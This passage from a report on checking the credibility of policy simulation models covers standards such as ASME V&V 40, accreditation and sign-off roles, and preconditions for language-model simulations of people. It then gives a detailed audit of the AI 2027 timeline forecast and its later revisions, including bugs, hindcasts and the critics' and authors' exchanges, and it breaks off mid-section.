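Medical device manufacturers use a related approach, ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. NASA says V&V 40 adapts several concepts from its own standard. The manufacturer states the question it wants to answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning its exact role in answering that question. It then judges the *model risk* from the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, and sets a goal for each kind of evidence that matches the risk.

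Suppose a company simulates the stresses in a heart implant. If it uses the simulation only to choose which size to test in the laboratory, the model's influence is low, because the test will reveal a bad choice. If it wants the simulation to replace the test, the consequence of a broken implant is the same but the model's influence is much higher, so the company needs much stronger validation. NASA would reason the same way. The main difference is that NASA defines a common set of grades, while V&V 40 lets a company define its own levels of rigour for each factor. This suits unusual models but makes two assessments harder to compare.

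In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance that builds on V&V 40. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA examines the evidence itself and can refuse to allow a device on the market, which partly answers the complaint about self-reporting. Few government policy models face an outside reviewer with that power, because the department that commissions a model usually also decides whether it is good enough.

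### Credible parts and an untested whole

All these schemes were designed for single models, but large policy questions often need several. The insulation model's output might go into a model of the electricity grid, whose output goes into a model of household bills. Small errors in each can add up, as Balci warned. Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed the available methods in June 2026, mainly with the car industry in mind, and concluded that none can yet determine the credibility of a combined simulation from that of its parts.

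One reason is that each model is valid only under certain conditions, and another model may give it inputs outside them. Suppose the ministry's programme also covers heat pumps, and engineers have tested the grid model with up to 30,000 new ones a year. If the grants model predicts 80,000, both models may deserve good grades, but the combined result depends on using the grid model far beyond the range in which it was tested. Reviewers should check the values that pass between models as well as the models themselves.

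Test data for the whole combination of models are often unavailable, particularly early in a project or when suppliers keep their data secret. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest asking instead how much each component model affects the result that matters for the decision. Sensitivity analysis doesn't quite answer this question because it ranks individual inputs, not whole models. Some statistical methods can detect links between components from a single run, but only linear ones.

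Barbedienne and colleagues propose replacing a component with a simpler or deliberately worse version to see what changes. Removing it entirely, as researchers often do with parts of neural networks, doesn't work here because the next model would lose its inputs. The ministry could, for example, replace its detailed forecast of heat pump sales with a straight line drawn through the last five years of sales. If the grid needs the same new cables either way, a low grade for the sales forecast may not matter much. If the plan changes, the forecast needs better evidence before anyone orders the cables.

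This is a sensible test, but their paper reviews methods and doesn't try it out. The result will also depend on the scenario, since a straight line may be fine in an ordinary year and badly wrong after a jump in gas prices. The ministry should repeat the test under the conditions that worry it most.

### Who signs

In the US Department of Defense, a model must be accredited before it is used, whatever its credibility grade. The accreditation authority is normally someone who is responsible for the work that will use the results and who relies on reports from the people who verified and validated the model. The model needs a new accreditation for each new use, so one accredited for planning supply convoys must be accredited again before anyone uses it to choose between missiles. A similar rule would have forced British officials to re-examine the rail model they borrowed for the West Coast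 competition.

After that competition collapsed, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior civil servant at the UK Treasury, led a review of the government's models. His final report, in March 2013, recommended that every business-critical model have a single senior responsible owner. Before anyone uses the results, the owner should confirm that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the model's limitations and that the intended use is suitable. Macpherson also wanted each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, to confirm every year that the department had a quality assurance system in place.

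The *Aqua Book*, the government's guide to producing analysis, puts this into practice. Its current edition describes four roles:

- The *commissioner* asks for the analysis and explains what it is for.
- The *analyst* does the work.
- The *assurer* checks it and must be independent of the analyst.
- The *approver* confirms that the checking was adequate and signs the work off.

The head of the grants policy might commission the insulation model. That person knows best what the model is for but has a strong interest in a favourable result, so someone else should approve the model.

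US civilian agencies often have looser arrangements than the military. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on environmental models recommends peer review, comparison with data, and analysis of sensitivity and uncertainty, with more effort for more important decisions. The guidance isn't legally binding and doesn't create a formal accreditation like the military's. The agency must still be able to defend its model in court if someone challenges a regulation that relies on it.

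In 2022, the UK's National Audit Office reviewed financial modelling in government and found progress since Macpherson's report, but also uneven quality assurance and weak analysis of uncertainty in some important models. Some departments had not published up-to-date lists of their business-critical models, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the lack of openness later that year. Without a list, outsiders can't find out which models to ask about, even if the department has checked them.

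### When the model simulates people

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that technical checks aren't enough for simulations that use language models to represent people, like the one of the graduation ceremony. They worry that officials may rely on a simulation that is wrong, and that people with bad intentions may exploit an accurate one. For example, a simulated crowd that helps planners design an evacuation can also help an attacker cause the most harm.

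They propose three preconditions for using such simulations in policy:

1. **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs.** Historical data may reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches them can present its effects as a fact about how a group behaves. Before such a simulation plays a significant role in a decision, its developers should work with the group to produce the calibration data, test the model against the group's own accounts and disclose which differences within the group it can't capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out of the simulation and state prominently that the results don't apply to it.
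2. **Don't simulate people without their participation.** The people affected should help to choose the scenarios, behavioural assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should also help to validate it, receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute the interpretation.
3. **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people harmed by its use should have a way to challenge it.

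Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and validated each simulation and how people have used it, and to keep these reports up to date.

The third precondition is the strongest, and most of it would improve any policy model. The second goes too far by treating every disagreement between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about their own behaviour, especially in situations they haven't faced, such as a bomb threat. A disagreement should require an explanation and, where possible, a comparison with what people have done. The call for detailed public reports also conflicts with the worry about misuse, since a full account of how a crowd simulation works could help an attacker. Developers of sensitive simulations may need to give an independent reviewer more detail than they publish.

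Luo and colleagues don't estimate what their preconditions would cost. Suppose the ministry uses language-model agents to simulate how tenants in four cities would respond to the grants. An invented budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Payments to 15 people at each of 12 workshops, at £100 each | £18,000 |
| Organising and running the workshops, at £3,000 each | £36,000 |
| Survey of 1,000 tenants to test the simulation, at £40 each | £40,000 |
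| Independent validation, 60 days at £900 | £54,000 |
| **Total** | **£148,000** |

The safeguards cost about 0.3% of a £50 million programme, which is cheap if they prevent a serious mistake. But if the simulation itself costs £30,000, they cost about five times as much as the simulation and could add several months. That would remove much of the appeal of language-model agents, which is that they are quicker and cheaper than asking real people. Once the ministry has paid to survey 1,000 tenants, it may be able to answer its question from the survey alone.

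## An audit of the AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group couldn't find a good scenario that followed such events all the way through. One of the story's research supplements, on timing, includes a simulation model. The model is a good subject for an audit because its code is public, an outsider examined it closely, and its authors answered the criticisms one by one.

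In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist from outside the group behind AI 2027, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique quotes the group's own report that, within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and team members had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, which works on science policy. The scenario therefore reached people close to government, but these figures don't show whether any official used the timeline model to make a decision. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal by someone who works on AI governance, mentions colleagues who made career decisions partly because they expect rapid progress, though as far as the writer knows, AI 2027 was never their only reason.

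### Time horizons as a model input

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the system completes with an 80% success rate. The AI 2027 timeline model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was roughly five times longer, so forecasters have to state which success rate they use.

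Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every 7 months. From 2024 they doubled about every 3.5 months, though that figure is based on only a few systems. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line on a graph as a good starting point for a forecast.

To make a forecast from this trend, a modeler has to decide what horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to the ability they want to predict. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and the people it timed were not top experts and didn't know the material beforehand. A system might therefore have a long horizon on these tasks and still struggle with the work of an AI company.

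### What the model predicts and how

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company can run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe slows progress, that no government or company deliberately slows it, and that supply chains are not disrupted.

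The first method, *time horizon extension*, works as follows:

1. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
2. Calculate how long the trend takes to get there from 15 minutes.
3. Add time for making the system fast and cheap enough, typically four months.
4. Shorten the total, because better AI speeds up AI research.
5. Subtract about a month, because companies have better systems than the ones they release.

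The second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimate when an AI system will match the best people on these tasks, then add the months needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's estimates include 18 months for handling longer tasks, 3 for handling large codebases, and 6 for working without automatic feedback. He gives this method more weight than the first.

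The program uses Monte Carlo sampling, with lognormal distributions for most of the inputs. For example, Lifland's median estimate for the horizon a superhuman coder needs is 10 years of work, with an 80% range from 1 month to 1,200 years, so each end of the range differs from the median by a factor of 120.

The table shows the median dates published in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed separate estimates.

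| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The AI 2027 scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their overall median forecasts were later.

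### The superexponential curve

In step 2, the program selects one of three kinds of growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time, 10% to growth that slows down, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave superexponential growth a 40% chance.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total time for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

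months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large *n* becomes, the total never reaches 45 months, so an infinite number of doublings fits into that time. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon, H, after *t* months:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 0.9. As *t* approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero and H approaches infinity. After that the formula is meaningless. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

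The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours, as the model does, and leaves out steps 3 to 5.

| Horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 18 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's threshold) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's threshold) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

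The 45 months depend only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% cut, so the starting horizon does not affect when the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The superexponential curve would take 44 months to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

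The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) answers this well. It treats doubling time as dependent on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On that reading, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The test doesn't show that the curve is wrong for a start at 15 minutes, but it does show that a user can't safely change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time, which the original write-up didn't explain.

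### Checking the problem

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months on METR's tasks, while Lifland thought it would need 10 years, 80 times as long. A reviewer would investigate a gap that large between two measurements of the same quantity. The estimates differ partly because Lifland was allowing for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. He thought six months would be enough on real tasks timed with the best people, and raised this to 10 years for METR's suite.

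The choice of threshold moves the forecast date by 28 months under exponential growth, but by only 8 months under superexponential growth, where the later doublings are very quick. Superexponential growth therefore makes a serious disagreement about what the forecast is measuring hard to see in the dates. Neither forecaster could test a threshold against data, because even the shorter one is eight times as long as METR's longest tasks, and Lifland's is more than 600 times as long.

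A government would also need to ask whether the arrival of a superhuman coder is the event it should plan for. A ministry preparing for job losses needs to know when ordinary firms will replace staff, which could happen long before or after an AI company automates its own coding. The forecast also assumes that no government slows AI development, so a minister considering that policy can use it to see what might happen without the policy, but not to compare the policy with the alternatives.

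### Checking the code against the write-up

The write-up of the second method shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI will match the best people in 2026. But titotal read the code and found that the program used dates the forecasters had typed in instead of the curve. The curve's 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland's inputs ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

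At first, titotal also alleged that the write-up omitted these typed-in dates, but withdrew the charge because a table listed them. The authors replied that the curve had informed their judgement but not determined it. They pointed out that two forecasters couldn't have had different dates if both dates had come straight from one curve. They have since added a sentence saying so.

The defence shows that the authors didn't hide the dates, but the criticism of their method still holds. A reader who saw a fitted curve in a method called "benchmarks and gaps" would reasonably think that benchmark data determined the first step. The authors now basically agree that the step had no point, and blame a lack of time.

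The forecasters also had to guess where RE-Bench scores would level off, as they presumably will, because the early part of the curve doesn't show this. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, while a score of 1.5 counts as matching the best people. An unrestricted fit by titotal put the ceiling near the current score of about 0.6, which would mean that AI never matches the best people. The forecasters were right to reject that result, since people had already scored much higher on the same tasks. But they also wrote that changing the ceiling hardly affected the forecast, when they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. They should at least have included 1.67, the average of METR's own estimates of the highest possible scores.

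The rest of the second method consists of estimates of gaps that no AI system has yet crossed. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that such lists have a poor record, because researchers keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepted the warning because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Lifland did allow 5.5 months for gaps nobody has thought of, and FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months.

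### The missing uncertainty

The program drew the length of the first doubling at random but fixed the cut at 10% in every superexponential run. The authors gave no reason for choosing 10%. The next table shows the results for other values, again leaving out steps 3 to 5.

| Cut per doubling | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
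| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

With Lifland's threshold, a cut of 5% gives a date almost two years later than a cut of 15%. Leaving this out was a clear mistake, and Lifland corrected it in an update in May 2025. The correction moved the median date by only about a month, because slower and faster values shift the median in opposite directions and more than half of the original runs didn't use the curve at all. The omission mattered more for estimating the chance of an unusually early or late date than for estimating the median.

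The model also used a fixed starting horizon of 15 minutes, although METR's estimate has error bars. The authors replied that this hardly matters, and they are right. Doubling or halving the starting horizon moves the date in the exponential case by 4.5 months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Running the model backwards

The most productive check was a hindcast, which the authors hadn't tried. In step 4, the program multiplies the pace of research on better algorithms by a number that rises as AI improves. A value of 1 means AI gives no help. The authors set the number at 1.1 for 2025, in line with Jurkovic's estimate that AI tools were making this research 3% to 30% faster.

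When titotal ran the equation back to 2022, the multiplier came out at about 0.6. That would mean research sped up by more than 80% in three years (titotal says 66%), far more than Jurkovic's estimate. A value below 1 also makes no sense, because it means researchers in 2022 were slower than they would have been without AI.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 in 2025 to 7.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The program applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. If *x* is the fraction of the way from 2025 to the superhuman coder, measured in progress and not in calendar time, the two versions are:

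published code: speed = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

intended: speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

| Fraction of the way, *x* | Published code | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (before 2025) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree at the start and the end, so checking those points would not have revealed the mistake. In between, the published code makes AI far too helpful far too early. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median for the first method nine months later. The authors admitted the error and wrote of the hindcast, "Had we tested it, we would have noticed and fixed the bug."

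Before looking at the corrected equation's results, they had collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had helped research. The results roughly matched those estimates. The model is now consistent with what its makers believe, but all six people were connected with the project, and nobody has measured the true values.

The hindcast of time horizons is a better test because it can be compared with METR's measurements. In the published model, the superexponential version fitted past horizons badly and the exponential version fitted them loosely. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fits much better, while the exponential one misses the earliest systems. The authors say the improvement was largely luck. They also warn against relying on hindcasts here, because METR's trend combines three sets of tasks and contains few systems. The warning is fair, but it applies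 equally to forecasts that start from the same trend.

### Different curves through the same history

To show how little past data constrain the model's structure, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. One was the superexponential curve, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. The other also grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. The two fits look almost identical on a graph up to 2025, but by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

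The critique then gives six stories about AI progress. Each arguably fits the data if the reader accepts that story's reasons for discounting some of the points. The dates show when AI would reach the two thresholds in each story.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
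| The faster trend since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off soon | Never | Never |

The authors liked this argument and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. They agreed that the data can't determine the shape of the curve, and defended faster-than-exponential growth on other grounds.

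Their main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. An AI system that could do every task people can do, however long, at least 80% of the time would have an infinite 80% horizon. No exponential curve becomes infinite in a finite time, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must have become faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

They also argue that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Very long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and a system that gets better at these skills should improve on many tasks at once. The critique's counterargument is that AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

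The argument from definition is valid, but it doesn't establish when growth speeds up or how sharply, and the forecast depends on both. Lifland later estimated how hard different doublings would be without checking what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a cut of about 7% per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. By his own estimates, the curve bends too much at first and too little later. He kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple. The authors now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, but titotal's objection to this particular curve still holds.

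Another structural criticism is that the model has too many parameters. The first method needs about nine and the second about five more, while METR's trend had 11 data points. The modelers reply that if they left out an important factor, they would have to adjust the answer by intuition anyway, and that writing the adjustment down is more transparent. This is a good reason to include the parameters, because readers can then change them. But most of the values are still judgements, so including them doesn't make the result better supported by data.

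### The graph that the public saw

On the AI 2027 website and on social media, the authors published a graph of METR's data with a steep curve running through it to 2027. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve didn't come from the model, as most readers would have assumed it did, and that he had meant it as a rough illustration. In the caption, each doubling was described as 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The authors later found that, because of a bug, the plotted curve didn't match the caption. The first version of the graph also left out the two earliest AI systems and plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

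These faults mattered because the authors compared new AI systems with the graph. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said the time horizons of OpenAI's latest models seemed to support "one of our predictions". The authors have apologised for the graph. They add that the model's typical run predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so a proper comparison would have favoured fast progress even more. That may be true, but the model didn't produce the graph's curve, so comparing new systems with that curve doesn't test the model.

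The model did not determine the scenario's date either. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the scenario's authors recalls that it was too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later, so they published it as it was. They had disclosed on the front page that their median forecasts were later than the story's date. The model is best treated as a check on whether 2027 was plausible.

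### What the corrections did to the forecast

The authors paid titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes. The May update, which Johnson's suggestions prompted, had already moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to February 2029. Its largest change, to the model's structure, added 13 months by taking better account of diminishing returns, where each further improvement in software needs more research than the last. Fixing the bug that titotal found then moved the median to November 2029.

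In total, the median moved by 27 months, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call this normal for a young field and give the example of a different model of AI progress, whose median moved from about 2040 to about 2030 when it was corrected. The example shows that errors can run in either direction, but it is also a reason for caution about all such models, including this one.

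The new median was well inside the original 80% range, which ran to 2039. Someone who had planned for the whole range would have had little to change, unlike someone who had planned for 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic had already used their judgement to set their overall forecasts later than most of their models' medians. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters similarly warn that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

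The authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They left RE-Bench out of their next model, released on 31 December 2025. Its simulations start in 2012 so that anyone can compare them with what actually happened.

### Whether to publish a flawed model

The critique ends by arguing that people shouldn't base major decisions on a model that has neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good fit to data. It recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

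The forecasters reply that nobody can avoid the question. A student deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on how soon AI will do lawyers' work, even if they never think about it. The forecasters argue that the evidence on this subject can't match that in physics, so the choice is between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model. They compare their work to American war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war but may leave officers less surprised by one. They also defend publishing a "least bad" model because it shows readers where the estimates come from, gives other researchers something to improve, and makes predictions that people can check over the next few years.

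*The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of titotal's technical points but objects to the conclusion. Its author worries more about underreaction than overreaction because most people are doing almost nothing about AI. In governance, there may be no plan that works under every timeline. Someone who expects drastic change within a few years might join the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases. When the best plans differ this much, even rough evidence about timing is valuable. The author admits that overreacting could damage the credibility of people in governance, and that this harm might be greater than the harm from underreacting.

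These replies rebut the claim that people should ignore any forecast that falls short of a physicist's standards, but they don't show that this model improves decisions. To show that, they would have to compare it with the simpler forecasts people could have used instead. METR's trend already suggested that AI might do month-long tasks within several years. The timeline model added a large chance that this would happen by 2027, which depended heavily on an arbitrary curve and a faulty equation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* suggests a middle course, in which people prepare for the worst case across a range of probabilities and use models to narrow the range.

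The rule for flood barriers shows who could have used the forecast. Under that rule, acting is worthwhile if the probability of the event is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. Suppose a government can pay now for security measures that are useful only if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. If the measures cost 10% of the loss they would prevent, they are worthwhile at both the original model's probability of 55% and the corrected model's 30%, so the errors don't affect the decision. If they cost 40% of the loss, they are worthwhile only at the original probability. Even the 30% figure mostly summarises the authors' judgement, so a government whose decision depends on the difference between 30% and 20% needs other evidence.

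Commentators also disagreed about who should review such models. The economist Tyler Cowen said the episode supported his view that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, answered that the critique was itself peer review and had worked. The critique found an important bug within about two months, which many journals would not have managed. But it came after the scenario had reached a huge audience, and titotal had planned to ignore the work before it became so popular. A government can't count on a volunteer to check a less famous model, or to finish before a decision is due, but it could pay someone like titotal to run the hindcast before publication.

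## How later AI forecast models and their data stand up

The AI 2027 team released a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025 and had revised its forecasts three times by November 2026. Nobody can yet check its long-range predictions against the outcome, but a reviewer can ask why the forecasts changed, whether other models independently support them, and how good the data are.

### The AI Futures Model

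AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation of AI research at a leading company, in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace the company's whole coding staff using 5% of its computing power. It is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder of the 2025 model, which also had to be 30 times as fast.
2. AI acquires *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher. The company then no longer needs human researchers.
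3. AI improves itself. The milestones are an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional.

The model measures capability as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company triples its compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. In the first stage, the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then simulates how quickly the company reaches that level, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help that AI gives researchers.

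The speed of the third stage depends heavily on two numbers. One is *m*, the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The other is β, which measures how fast new improvements become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take *b* times as long as the one before:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Eli Lifland's median values are 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β, so *b* is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But *m* is uncertain, and if it were about a quarter higher, above 0.315, *b* would be below 1. Better taste alone could then cause an explosion, with progress continuing to speed up, as it does in 38% of his simulations.

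According to the paper, only some of the parameter values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The table shows the basis for some important values.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past time horizons | METR's measurements |
| How fast research taste improves | Inferred from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Future compute and staff | Projections from recent trends |
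| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement (one author asks whether a month is enough or 100 years are needed) |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement, supported by a theoretical argument |
| Speed of research with unlimited coders | Judgement, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times |

The best data describe the past. The inputs that describe automation, which is what the model is for, are mostly judgements.

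Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because companies might run short of training data. He moved the date by which he is 90% confident it will exist from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, partly because of private information that he didn't describe.

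These adjustments are sensible, since both men know of factors the model leaves out. But they mean that an accurate forecast would not necessarily mean the model was accurate, so a reviewer should score the raw output and the adjusted forecast separately. Lifland wrote in December 2025 that his instinct to adjust the 2025 model's dates later looked right. By November 2026 he was forecasting faster progress again, so it is too early to say whether the instinct helped.

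### What each change in the forecast shows

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The time-horizon method in the original 2025 model had given January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the date moved 3 to 5 years later. The group broke down the five-year change:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
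| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year later |
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year later |

Slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons accounts for only about 0.6 of the five years. Part of the first row came from the interpolation bug that titotal had found, and most of the rest came from changes in how the group represented AI research. This is a clear case of structural uncertainty because, given nearly the same history, two sets of equations produced answers years apart. The original 80% range included 2031, but it was wide because inputs such as the required horizon had huge ranges, and it made no allowance for faulty equations.

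The next update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), went the other way, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason it lists is a switch to METR's revised time horizons. A forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is very sensitive to its latest data, even when its basic structure stays the same.

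In August 2026, the group tried to rely less on time horizons. AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

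months to automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would give and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months. The next table keeps *U* at 20 and changes *u* and *d*.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
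| 1.04 times (roughly his lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 times (from a survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.6 months | Summer 2027 |

This method is much easier to check than one that needs a horizon for a job nobody has timed, but its date still moves by almost three years within the range of existing estimates. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

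Then in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a factor that high in November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress.

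Lifland and colleagues updated the model by discarding every simulated history that didn't match the factor of 1.7, while keeping the same equations and parameter ranges. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later.

Filtering makes sense if the equations are right and the true parameter values are unusual. However, such a surprise is also evidence that the equations are wrong, which filtering can't correct. Filtering can also leave very few runs. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 40 in 1,000 matched. The group looked into why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. It also made several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher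 in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It took him about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets it out in two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · [log(C · S) − log E])

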